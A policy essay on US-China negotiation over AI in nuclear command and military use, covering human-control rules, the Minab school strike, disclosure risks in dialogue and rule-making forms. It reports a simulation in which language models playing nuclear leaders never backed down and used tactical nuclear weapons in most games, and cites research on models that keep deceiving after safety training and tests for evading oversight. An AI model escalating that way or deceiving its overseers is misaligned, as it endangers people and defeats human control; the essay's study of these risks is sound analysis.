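On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had little time but correctly judged the report a false alarm, partly because he did not expect a real attack to begin with so few. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. A modern officer whose screen shows only "attack, 97 percent" would have less information for judging whether the warning was false.

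#### Advice

Staff officers may use a model to draft the leader's options and predict how the other side would react to each. The 2024 understanding does not cover this use, although it may be where AI has the most influence. A missile fired from the other side of the world arrives in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine arrives sooner, so a leader would have little time to decide. A leader who picks from three options that software wrote minutes earlier has made the decision in a sense, but only from what the software produced. Qi worries about this dependence because biased data, manipulation or a cyberattack could distort the advice.

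Control here could mean that people write the list of options before any crisis, that the list always includes waiting, and that the senior adviser states her own judgement before she sees the machine's output. Each government could adopt these practices on its own and tell the other that it had.

#### Authorisation

In 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A rule should say that a person with legal authority must give the order, and that silence never counts as consent. Specialists distinguish systems in which a person must approve each action ("human in the loop") from those in which a person supervises and can intervene ("human on the loop"). In his reply to Sisson, Sun says that nuclear command must keep strictly to one or the other. But with a human only on the loop, a machine could proceed unless someone stopped it in time, and most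 people would say that this breaks the 2024 promise. The negotiators should close that gap explicitly.

Delegates would also need to discuss emergency arrangements. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. Such a system keeps humans in control only if a surviving officer, not just a machine, decides whether to launch. Delegates can agree on what counts as human control without admitting that their country has a similar system.

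#### Launch

Crews check the launch order and carry it out. Rules could require at least two people to act and forbid software from choosing new targets after the order. Machines may still be useful for blocking launches, as permissive action links already are. Under a simple rule, a machine could prevent a launch but never begin one. Commanders would accept this rule reluctantly, because an enemy might try to trigger the block.

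#### Why Sun rejects a total ban

Sun calls it "unrealistic" to ban AI completely from NC3, which would mean keeping it out of all five steps, and wants both sides to consider the possible benefits as well as the risks. Software that correctly identifies a reflection could prevent another false alarm, and software that sorts signals faster gives leaders more time to think. Qi adds that the two powers have to manage large, complex systems in which AI sits at many points between people and machines, so keeping only the final launch decision under human control would leave most of the risk in place. Negotiators would also struggle to agree on which programs count as AI. The satellites and radio links that carry nuclear warnings also carry ordinary military traffic, where neither side would accept a ban.

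There is a good argument for a narrower ban at the warning step. No country has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so engineers must train a warning model on simulations and tests, and nobody can be sure how it would perform in a real attack. An official could accept everything Sun says about benefits and still insist that a learned model may filter signals but must never declare an attack. That prohibition would be the kind of mutually acceptable red line he is looking for, and the filter's design would remain secret.

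### Evidence from Minab

All these rules assume that a person in the chain makes a difference. The war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 is a reason to examine that assumption. The South China Morning Post described the American military's use of AI in the war as unusually extensive. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

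People reportedly made the decision to strike. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose model Claude reportedly ran inside the system, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in that strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). If people did make the decision, the strike would have met every version of the rule Bessent described.

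The cause is in dispute. Press reports that cite American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. These explanations could all be true, but each points to a different remedy. If the information was old, officers working without AI might have made the same mistake, and the useful rule would require someone to check the age of the data before a strike. If officers ignored warnings, the rule should let anyone who raises a doubt stop the strike. If they relied too much on AI, the remedy may be to limit how many targets one person can approve in an hour.

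More than 1,000 targets in a day is at least one every 86 seconds on average, which could leave little time to review each one. Many officers share such work, so each may have had much longer, and the public does not know how long anyone spent on Minab. The two governments could still discuss a minimum review time, or a requirement that the approving officer record what she checked. Sun gives a general reason for such rules in his reply to Sisson, where he writes that in many systems the human role amounts to formal approval or "symbolic oversight".

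Minab is relevant to US-China talks because Chinese planners study American operations, though critics may object that the war was with Iran and that Minab does not directly concern China. The planners may conclude that speed won the campaign or that it killed the children. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the People's Liberation Army already wants AI to help it act faster than its opponents. Without clear limits, he expects commanders to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war.

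### Evidence from simulated crises

Experiments with language models give some idea of what those recommendations might be. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games in all. Each turn, the models chose from a ladder of actions ranging from concessions to all-out nuclear war.

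In 95 percent of the games, at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give way or withdraw, even when losing, though some reduced the violence for a time. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This is worrying because a real nuclear warning also comes with a deadline.

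The results should not be read as a forecast. The models were playing a game with no real casualties, and the rules and the list of actions may have encouraged escalation. All three models are older than those that armed forces could use today, and a newer model might behave better or worse. More importantly for human control, the models in Payne's games made the decisions without any people involved, whereas both governments promise that a person will be in charge. Negotiators need to know whether an officer under pressure would follow similar advice from a model.

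An experiment could test how AI advice affects officers' decisions under time pressure, and neither government would need to reveal anything. A Track 2 group could give retired American and Chinese officers the same invented crisis, show half of them a model's recommendation, and compare their choices, first with an hour to decide and then with ten minutes. Liao complains that there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and wants experts to "do this homework before paying a terrible price". The officers' choices would also give drafters evidence for setting a minimum review time.

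## Discussing AI risk without disclosing secrets

Officers can compare their reactions to a fictional crisis without describing a real weapon. But most of what the two countries need to discuss is real, and a delegate can reveal a secret by answering a question, refusing to answer, or even asking one.

### What can leak

The most obvious leak is disclosing a classified fact, such as how long an American officer has to check a satellite alarm. This can be a crime even if everyone in the room had already guessed the fact, so experienced delegates are careful. Weaknesses are harder to guard because many are not classified. An engineer who mentions that her company's image-recognition software fails in heavy snow may think she is describing an ordinary defect. If the same software guides a drone, the other side could use that information to time an attack.

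A delegate can also reveal that a capability exists without describing it. If American experts ask three times in one morning whether Chinese models can design toxins, their hosts may conclude that an American model can. Know-how usually leaks through people trying to be helpful. A team that explains in detail how it trained a model to refuse dangerous requests has also explained how to make a model do whatever its owner wants.

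A 2024 IAPS paper on unofficial talks, by Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, sorts such leaks into two groups. "Proliferation" is the spread of information about how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) abilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" is the spread of information, against a government's wishes, about how capable its country's AI already is. Revealing a weakness or the existence of a capability belongs in the second group, while a classified fact can belong in either.

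A disclosure is unintended if the government did not choose to make it. Governments sometimes reveal their strength on purpose, and arms control agreements have worked partly because openness reduced the fear of surprise attack. But if a scholar reveals the same information on her own initiative because she thinks candour builds trust, the disclosure is unintended. Often nobody decides to reveal anything, but participants compare which research their institutions fund, and the answers show roughly what those institutions can do.

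Such disclosures can do harm. A rival that learns how good a country's AI cyber-defence is may spend more on attack, or look for a strategy that avoids the defence. If it learns that the AI in a power grid is fragile, it knows what to attack. Uncertainty also deters, so a rival that knows exactly what it faces may take greater risks. Guest and Williams are less sure that disclosure speeds up an AI race. In one formal model, disclosure made racing more dangerous, but in a later one it did so only where a small lead greatly improves the chance of finishing first.

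### The 2024 list of safer subjects

Guest and Williams then list subjects that experts can discuss with little danger of either kind of leak. Several are company practices for reducing risk, such as testing models before release, hiring outside auditors, and red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults. These practices come from a survey that seems to have involved only Western institutions, so Chinese participants may know useful ones that Americans do not. Delegates can also compare national laws, for example on whether one regulator or several should handle AI. They can discuss which risks need international action and which acts both sides should prohibit. They can also discuss how to keep dangerous AI from spreading to other countries and groups, including what researchers should publish and whether the world needs a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

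Delegates can also discuss more technical subjects, including how AI might cause a catastrophe and what published research implies. One study found that language models trained to deceive went on deceiving after ordinary safety training. Delegates can also share techniques that make AI safer without making it much more useful, such as ways to keep several AI systems safe when they interact, discourage a system from seeking power, and detect abnormal behaviour. IAPS proposes that they discuss general frameworks for testing, as well as the technical details of one kind of test, which checks whether a model has abilities that would help it evade human oversight.

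These subjects are safe only while the participants keep to public information. If a delegate says that her company has started red teaming for a particular danger, her listeners may infer that its model has become capable of causing it. They may infer the same if the company suddenly tightens its security. Describing how a company audits its models can reveal their design or training data, and describing how it protects their weights can help someone steal them. Even if it gives no details, a delegation that keeps returning to AI-designed biological weapons will seem, rightly or wrongly, to have seen something worrying in its laboratories.

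Organisers can easily limit what delegates reveal through their emphasis on particular risks by agreeing on a list of risks beforehand and giving each the same amount of time. Delegates can also give the same refusal to every question about unreleased models, since refusing only the sensitive questions would reveal which ones are sensitive.

Guest and Williams deliberately left out leaks outside the agenda, such as spying made easier by foreign travel. Their paper also predates a change in what companies publish. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In 2024, saying something like this at a private meeting would have been a serious disclosure. Delegates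 preparing for talks should therefore check what their own companies have already announced, because they may be withholding information that is already public.

### Technical and non-technical subjects

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, a 2025 commentary from the American research organisation RAND, advises Washington to avoid cooperation on technical matters and concentrate on subjects such as risk management and incident reporting.

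Many safety techniques can also make models more capable. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can be used to train a model to carry them out. Scientists study how models work internally mainly to check that the models are safe, but in a few cases this research has inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to developers who cannot buy the best chips.

Safety measures can also encourage risk-taking. RAND compares them to seatbelts and brakes, which let people drive faster. American officials once refused to share permissive action links with Pakistan because they feared Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, a Chinese commander might use a somewhat more reliable AI system where he would not have trusted the old one.

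Non-technical subjects avoid most of these problems, and the United States has more to learn on some of them. When RAND published its commentary, all three Chinese AI regulations in force required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still debating how to design it.

RAND raises an objection to its own advice. China has highly skilled researchers who will probably discover most of the same things eventually, so keeping a finding secret may only delay them. RAND accepts much of this but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. Progress has sped up since January 2025, which strengthens the reply. But know-how also spreads outside meetings, including through distillation, and a careful conversation about audits adds little to what already spreads that way. In response to American accusations of distillation, China says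 that the method is neutral and that American developers also use it on Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*.

The larger difficulty is that RAND's boundary between technical and non-technical discussion guards against proliferation much better than against disclosure. "Which risk worries you most?" is a non-technical question, but an honest answer may reveal what a laboratory has just seen. Two engineers can have a technical discussion about a published method for detecting abnormal behaviour and reveal almost nothing. Planners can check for both risks by asking whether a proposed remark teaches the listener how to build something and whether it draws on non-public information.

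### What American law stops people from saying

President Barack Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A private laboratory's discovery about its own model is therefore not normally classified unless the laboratory made the discovery for the government. Nuclear weapon design is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act treats it as secret no matter who works it out.

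People who have held a security clearance remain bound by a nondisclosure agreement after they leave government. This matters in Track 2 talks, where many participants are former officials. If a newspaper prints a classified document, they are still not allowed to confirm that it is genuine. Officials can also classify a compilation of facts that are harmless individually, so a former planner who summarizes American targeting practice should submit the summary for review before sharing it, even if she drew only on open documents.

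Classification also affects the exchange of testing methods that Bessent has described. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes slows their release. It describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models. If so, secrecy rules may most restrict the American delegates who know the most about government testing.

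Export rules bind people who have never held a clearance. Under the Export Administration Regulations, telling a foreign national about controlled technology counts as an export even if the conversation takes place in Washington. The Commerce Department's control list covers encryption software, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, and technology for producing certain pathogens. The rules don't cover published information or most university research that scientists intend to publish. A professor can give a Chinese colleague her published paper but, if the technology is on the list, may need a licence to explain the unpublished settings that made the method work. She may also need one to carry the code to Beijing on her laptop. Another rule forbids supplying even unlisted technology to someone the speaker knows will use it for chemical or biological weapons.

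The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, which took effect on 8 April 2025, mainly affects what participants carry or send. It prohibits or restricts commercial deals that would give China and certain other countries access to large amounts of Americans' personal data, including anonymised data. The threshold is lowest for genomic data, at more than 100 people, and rises to 1,000 for biometric identifiers and 10,000 for health or financial records.

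The rule can obstruct work on a subject that is otherwise open. For example, it could stop an American company from giving a Chinese partner the voiceprints of 2,000 customers so that the two can build a better detector of cloned voices, though they could still compare how their detectors work. Official US government business is exempt. An unpaid exchange between universities may also fall outside the rule, which concerns commercial transactions, but organisers should check with a lawyer.

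### What Chinese law stops people from saying

China's legislature revised the State Secrets Law in February 2024, effective 1 May. Like the American order, the law has three levels of secrecy, but it lists broader subjects, including economic and social development and science and technology as well as defence and foreign affairs. A Chinese official could lawfully treat a plan for computing power as a state secret even if an American would consider it business information.

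The revision also introduced "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause some harm if leaked. A ministry delegate may therefore be unable to hand over an ordinary draft. Government bodies must watch for secrets that emerge when someone combines separate datasets, which is similar to the American concern about compilations. People in secret posts need approval to go abroad, and restrictions continue for a time after they leave the post. Taking a document or device that contains state secrets out of the country also requires permission.

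China's Data Security Law of 2021 classifies data by the harm that leaking or misusing them would cause. "Core data", which concern national security, the main supports of the economy, important aspects of people's lives and major public interests, receive the strictest protection. "Important data" come next, and sector regulators and local authorities draw up their own catalogues of them. Companies must pass a government security assessment before sending important data abroad, but since March 2024 they have not needed one for data that no authority has declared important. A Chinese laboratory could therefore probably describe how it tests a model for electricity companies, but might not be able to send the grid records it used abroad.

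The Data Security Law also forbids anyone to give a foreign court or law-enforcement agency data stored in China without official approval. If an American delegation includes someone from the FBI, its Chinese counterparts may be unable to share a file they had already offered to the scholars.

These laws reflect a different idea of what is at stake, which includes the Communist Party's hold on power. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI could threaten that hold, and that he named American models among the dangers. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, took Chen's article to mean that Beijing would never trade control of data or political security for an international safety agreement. An American who presses a Chinese engineer for a data set is therefore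 asking for something that the engineer cannot give and that the Chinese government considers a political matter.

In practice, an American engineer can speak freely unless a specific rule forbids it, while her Chinese counterpart will often need official permission to discuss a subject. If he is slow to answer, he may only be waiting for approval. Organisers can reduce the delay by exchanging written questions several weeks in advance. Delegates can bring cleared remarks, published papers and a laptop that holds nothing else.

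### A dangerous finding at four levels of detail

Suppose an American laboratory finds, before release, that its new model gives inexperienced people real help with one stage of producing a dangerous pathogen. The laboratory has told its own government. American officials would like Chinese laboratories to check their models for the same problem, because a terrorist could use a model from either country. The officials could choose how much to tell Beijing about the finding.

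| Level | What American officials tell Beijing | What Chinese officials can do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning | One model has crossed a threshold for biological misuse, and the laboratory has added safeguards | Order tests of Chinese models | Confirms that an American model has the ability |
| 2. Kind of help | The general stage of the work, roughly how much novices improved, and which type of safeguard reduced the danger | Aim the tests properly and adopt similar safeguards | Shows how capable the model is, and where its safeguards are new |
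| 3. Test method | How the evaluators designed the trial and drew out the model's best performance | Repeat the trial and compare results | Gives away techniques that may improve a model; may need a licence |
| 4. Evidence | The questions, the model's answers, or access to the model | Confirm the finding directly | Passes on dangerous instructions and possibly a way around the safeguards |

The first level reveals almost nothing new if the company has already announced the threshold publicly, as OpenAI did for cybersecurity. But it may not achieve much. Testers who treat such dangers as a matter of content security, as one Chinese institute did with chemicals, might respond to a bare warning by checking whether their model produces banned words, then report that they found no problem. They might also suspect that the Americans were boasting or trying to slow them down.

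The second level corrects the first misunderstanding by explaining that the danger lies in how much the model adds to a beginner's ability. The risk of disclosing this depends mostly on timing. If officials disclose it before the safeguards are working, a foreign intelligence service learns where the model is weak. Afterwards, it mainly learns how good the model is. Officials can reduce the risk by giving broad bands instead of scores.

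At the third level, RAND's advice applies, as does the concern of Bucknall and colleagues that testing models for biological and nuclear dangers involves national security information that could leak to a partner. Publishing the method would remove the licensing problem, but it would also make the method available to criminals. Officials could still discuss the parts that both countries have already published, such as the need for a comparison group without access to the model. The fourth level has no good use between rivals. If Chinese officials doubt the finding, they can run their own tests on their own models, which the warning is meant to prompt anyway.

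A reasonable plan would be to give the warning as soon as the American government has confirmed the finding, and the second level once the safeguards work. The same plan would suit a discovery by a Chinese laboratory, but the laboratory would probably need official approval before saying anything, and the result might count as a state secret or important data. The two governments could agree in advance who would give that approval and how quickly.

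### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Two American companies have since had to make a similar choice in public. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They explained that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They also said that the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which mathematicians designed to resist future quantum computers, were safe. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The dates would help a rival work out how fast the models had improved and how long the American government had known.

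According to VandeHei, the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the government's AI testing centre about their progress since the summer. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it, but it is unclear whether all of them complied. The companies responded publicly by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

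The companies used the rediscovery argument to defend continued research while keeping their own methods secret, which makes sense only if delaying others is worthwhile. Some evidence suggests that rediscovery is likely but probably not immediate. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a 30 November report in which researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. They rated 25 of the weaknesses critical. Yet Chen Libo, a security engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, says in Global Times' *AI turns flaw-hunting into a contest over national data security* that Chinese models still lag on harder tasks, such as finding bugs in mature, widely used software.

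A delay is useful here because defenders can fix the problem by switching to the new standards, without having to understand it. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, several years early. A delay cannot protect everything, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, as the NSA warns in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The biological case is harder because the public has no equivalent upgrade, so a warning without details helps only the people who control a model.

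Anthropic had been more open when less was at risk. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in service. On 30 November the company reported weaknesses in one branch of post-quantum cryptography and published its most important papers and proofs, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Anthropic称AI发现部分新加密技术漏洞 暂不存在威胁*. It had also given the results to outside cryptographers and the American government. The company kept its methods secret only when people were relying on the mathematics in which it had found weaknesses. Delegates could adopt the same rule for any flaw, publishing the method if nobody depends on the flawed system and otherwise announcing only the danger and the remedy.

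Announcing a danger without the details also has drawbacks, and the first attempt went badly. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of sensitive networks to upgrade at once, citing unspecified discoveries by AI companies, while the NSA and two other agencies denied any "immediate and widespread threat" in a joint statement. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." Bitcoin fell to a two-year low the next day. Segal observes in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that many people took the warnings to mean that current encryption was already unsafe, which the agencies had not said.

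The secret also began to come out. The Standard's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* notes that the Financial Times named OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December, two days before they confirmed it, and reported that the flaws did not affect RSA, one of the most common algorithms. Officials had also published a possible clue. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that NSA guidance told operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites. The list may have nothing to do with the discoveries, but foreign analysts will have checked it for a connection.

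*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) explains that the statement of 5 December was partly an attempt to repair the damage. It was clearer mainly because the companies said which standards were unaffected and what people should do. Officials warning a rival government would need to include both kinds of information in their first message, because a foreign ministry has even less reason than the market to assume the best.

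### Did anyone tell Beijing?

Nothing public suggests that Washington or the companies told Beijing before the announcements. OpenAI and Anthropic mention reporting only to the American government. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. In China, neither 凤凰网's summary of the companies' statement, *OpenAI与Anthropic联合声明：AI发现现有互联网加密技术弱点* (2026), nor Global Times mentions any notice to Chinese officials. A private message is possible but unlikely, given the fear that China might steal the work. The planned incident line was not yet working in mid-November, so it could hardly have carried such a message.

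The silence gave China reason for concern. Chinese banks and ministries rely on international algorithms as well as China's own standards, and they cannot tell from the announcements which are affected. Officials in Beijing can also reasonably ask whether the NSA, whose work includes breaking foreign codes, used the months of secrecy to read Chinese traffic. No public evidence shows that it did. Global Times describes the issue as a contest over who finds the flaws first, and argues for strong Chinese models that can find and repair them without foreign permission. This is an example of the security dilemma, since a step Americans took to protect their own networks has given China another reason to build up its capabilities.

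An American intelligence officer would reply that any private notice might help Chinese specialists look for the flaws, and that Beijing would be unlikely to reciprocate. That is a strong argument against sharing the names of the algorithms, but a much weaker one against sending Beijing the public statement an hour before its release. Chinese officials would have learned only what the rest of the world was about to read, and they would have had time to prepare their banks for disruption.

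## Writing a rule where no custom exists

No rule obliged Washington to warn Beijing about the cryptography findings, even an hour early. Governments have settled habits for many dangerous situations, such as two warships meeting at sea, so officers know roughly what to expect. They have had only a few years to form such habits for AI. The two governments could wait for an unwritten rule to develop, as rules between states often do, but this usually depends on conditions that military AI mostly lacks.

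### Custom

International lawyers call an unwritten rule custom when states follow it consistently and accept that the law obliges them to. The Statute of the International Court of Justice, the main court for disputes between states, describes it as "a general practice accepted as law". Rolling out a red carpet for visiting presidents is a habit rather than a custom in this sense, because governments don't consider it a legal duty.

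Custom can form quickly when everybody can see the conduct. In October 1957 the first Soviet satellite, Sputnik, crossed dozens of countries without Moscow having asked their permission. None of them protested, the United States soon launched a satellite of its own, and within a few years governments treated free passage in orbit as a right. In 1969 the International Court of Justice confirmed that custom can form in a short time if the practice is extensive and nearly uniform and includes the states most affected.

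Little of what armed forces do with AI is as visible as a satellite. To identify a custom, a lawyer would want to know whether the analyst who rejected the AI-written report on the Chinese cargo ship acted out of legal duty or ordinary caution, and whether other navies make similar checks. Only the armed forces concerned could answer, and they have good reasons not to. The public learned of the case months later from a news broadcast.

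Even visible restraint does not prove a legal obligation. When the International Court of Justice considered the legality of nuclear weapons in 1996, no state had used one in war for half a century. The judges still found no customary ban, because governments disagreed about whether the restraint reflected a legal duty, and some nuclear powers maintained that they had always been free to use the weapons. Similarly, if no American or Chinese machine fires on a person without human approval in the next ten years, each government could say that it never had reason to allow it.

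Custom also depends on states doing roughly the same thing year after year. Armed forces can now replace a model within months, and the habits officers formed using software that labels images are a poor guide to using software that plans an operation.

### Tacit agreement

The economist Thomas Schelling described a quicker route that needs neither law nor conversation. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he reported asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each person picked noon because it stood out and the other person would probably notice that too.

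Schelling thought that enemies find limits in war in much the same way. The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War held back poison gas. Every commander could recognise "no gas" as a limit, while "a little gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, which enemies cannot easily settle by watching each other. On this account, limits hold best when they are simple and crossing them is a difference in kind, not degree.

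The equivalent of "no gas" for military AI would be "no AI", which neither government wants. Most other possible rules are matters of degree, such as how long an officer must look at a target or how much of a plan software may write. Compliance with them is also hard to observe. Any army doctor can recognise gas casualties, but a missile aimed by software leaves the same crater as one aimed by a person. If the Chinese navy quietly adopted a limit, the American navy would probably not notice and would have no reason to reciprocate.

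The decision to use nuclear weapons is a single event, plainly different from anything short of it, which may be why leaving that decision to AI became the first act in military AI that both governments recognised as prohibited. They still had to put the limit into words, since neither could see who or what controlled the other's launch. Seven months earlier, CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) suggested that agreements on this point "could begin a norm".

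### How norms spread

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink explained how a norm might begin and spread. Committed people first persuade a few governments, usually with the help of an organisation such as the Red Cross. Once about a third of the world's states agree, many others quickly follow, partly because they want to look like respectable members of international society. Eventually officials take the norm so much for granted that they stop debating it. Finnemore and Sikkink add that numbers are not enough, because a norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain "critical" states.

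About 60 governments supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Campaigners for the ban could show photographs of people who had lost their legs, and nobody disputed that landmines had injured them. Campaigners on military AI have few public incidents to point to and can seldom prove what part the software played. For example, the public still does not know whether AI contributed to the recent strike on the school in Minab.

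A large majority of states has nevertheless called for negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the Red Cross as saying that 163 states, about 84 percent of the UN's members, did so in a resolution that a UN committee approved in the autumn. Yet the United States and Russia opposed binding rules weeks later. The landmine ban offers little encouragement, because neither the United States nor China joined it, and both would be critical to any norm on military AI.

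### What the wider forums have settled

International meetings have produced principles and a timetable but no binding rule, and support has fallen as the texts have become more specific. At the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding "call to action". China did not endorse the more detailed document from the Seoul summit in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 governments signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

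The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit. Supporters promise measures such as legal reviews, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. China is not among the 54 other countries that support it. Chinese officials might accept many of the measures but still not want to join a declaration that Washington drafted.

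The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. On 21 November 2026, after five days in Geneva, the members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but left its legal nature open. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the text uses "develop" instead. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

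Delegates also still disagree about what they are regulating. At the March session the chair's text described a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". In 2018 China had proposed a much narrower definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, which required, among other things, that it be impossible to stop once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so banning it would restrict almost nobody. The American delegation reportedly objected in March to the phrase "human control" and offered "good faith human judgment and care" instead. Washington and Beijing therefore cannot take a finished rule from Geneva, although they could use parts of the chair's wording.

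### Choosing the form of a commitment

If the two governments write their own rule, they can choose among several forms. The faster ones are usually vaguer and cheaper to break.

| Form | Speed | Clarity | Cost of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel statements, in which each government publishes its own text | Days | Low, unless both texts match | Mostly embarrassment |
| Joint statement, with one agreed text | Weeks or months | Better, if lawyers compare the two languages | The other side can quote the text and cancel linked plans |
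| Memorandum of understanding between ministries or armed forces | Months or years | High on practical duties and contacts | The other side can suspend the arrangement |
| Treaty | Years | Highest, with definitions and procedures | A breach of international law, which may end the treaty |

The September 2026 summit shows how parallel statements can differ in substance. The White House list, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), records the leaders' agreement that Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports their agreement that Iran "should honor its commitment" not to develop one. The American wording is a permanent prohibition, while the Chinese wording calls on Iran to keep its own promise. Both governments could quote their text accurately and still disagree about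 what Iran must do.

The two governments can also make matching statements in parallel, as they did on nuclear weapons in 2024. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, stress that neither president made his promise conditional on the other's. Each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, and the two negotiated only when and where to say so. The advantage of this method is that neither side has to prove it received something in return. But because the promises are unconditional, the method works best for those that neither side was tempted to break.

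Drafting a joint statement makes governments face their differences, and the text can record those they fail to settle. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the two governments set out their views on Asia in separate paragraphs before listing the views they shared. A statement on AI could do the same with "human control" and "human judgment", so later readers would at least know the difference was deliberate.

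Memoranda suit armed forces because they can name the duties and the offices responsible, but they can be slow to negotiate. Xinhua's list includes a promise, absent from the White House list, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The drafters were still making slow progress in November.

A treaty carries the most legal weight, but in the United States it needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, and the software it covers could be obsolete before they vote. Legal force also does not prevent cheating. In 2014 Washington publicly accused Moscow of breaking their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. After five years of trying to bring Russia back into compliance, the United States withdrew as a last resort in 2019, ending a treaty that had lasted more than thirty years and been worth having.

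Some Americans want no binding text. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports continuous dialogue, voluntary norms and crisis channels, and opposes formal frameworks and verifiable metrics. It argues that talks can gradually lead to constraints that hurt whichever side honours them. It offers the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow as a model of talking without arms control.

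The objection is strong against limits on how capable each side's AI may become, because a government that cheated could gain a lasting lead. It is weaker against a ban on letting uncrewed boats fire unprompted. The United States would lose little by keeping that ban even if China did not, since American commanders would not want their own boats to start a war. The hotline is also an awkward example, because Washington and Moscow created it through a signed memorandum in June 1963 and concluded a treaty limiting nuclear tests within two months.

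### The 2015 promise on cyber theft

The closest precedent for a US-China rule without custom behind it is the promise on commercial cyber theft that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in Washington on 25 September 2015. Spying was an old practice that no general law forbade. The United States wanted to distinguish stealing secrets for a government, which it did itself, from stealing them to help companies, which it said it did not do.

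The promise followed considerable pressure. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking companies. In the weeks before Xi's visit, American officials signaled that they were preparing sanctions, and Beijing sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate.

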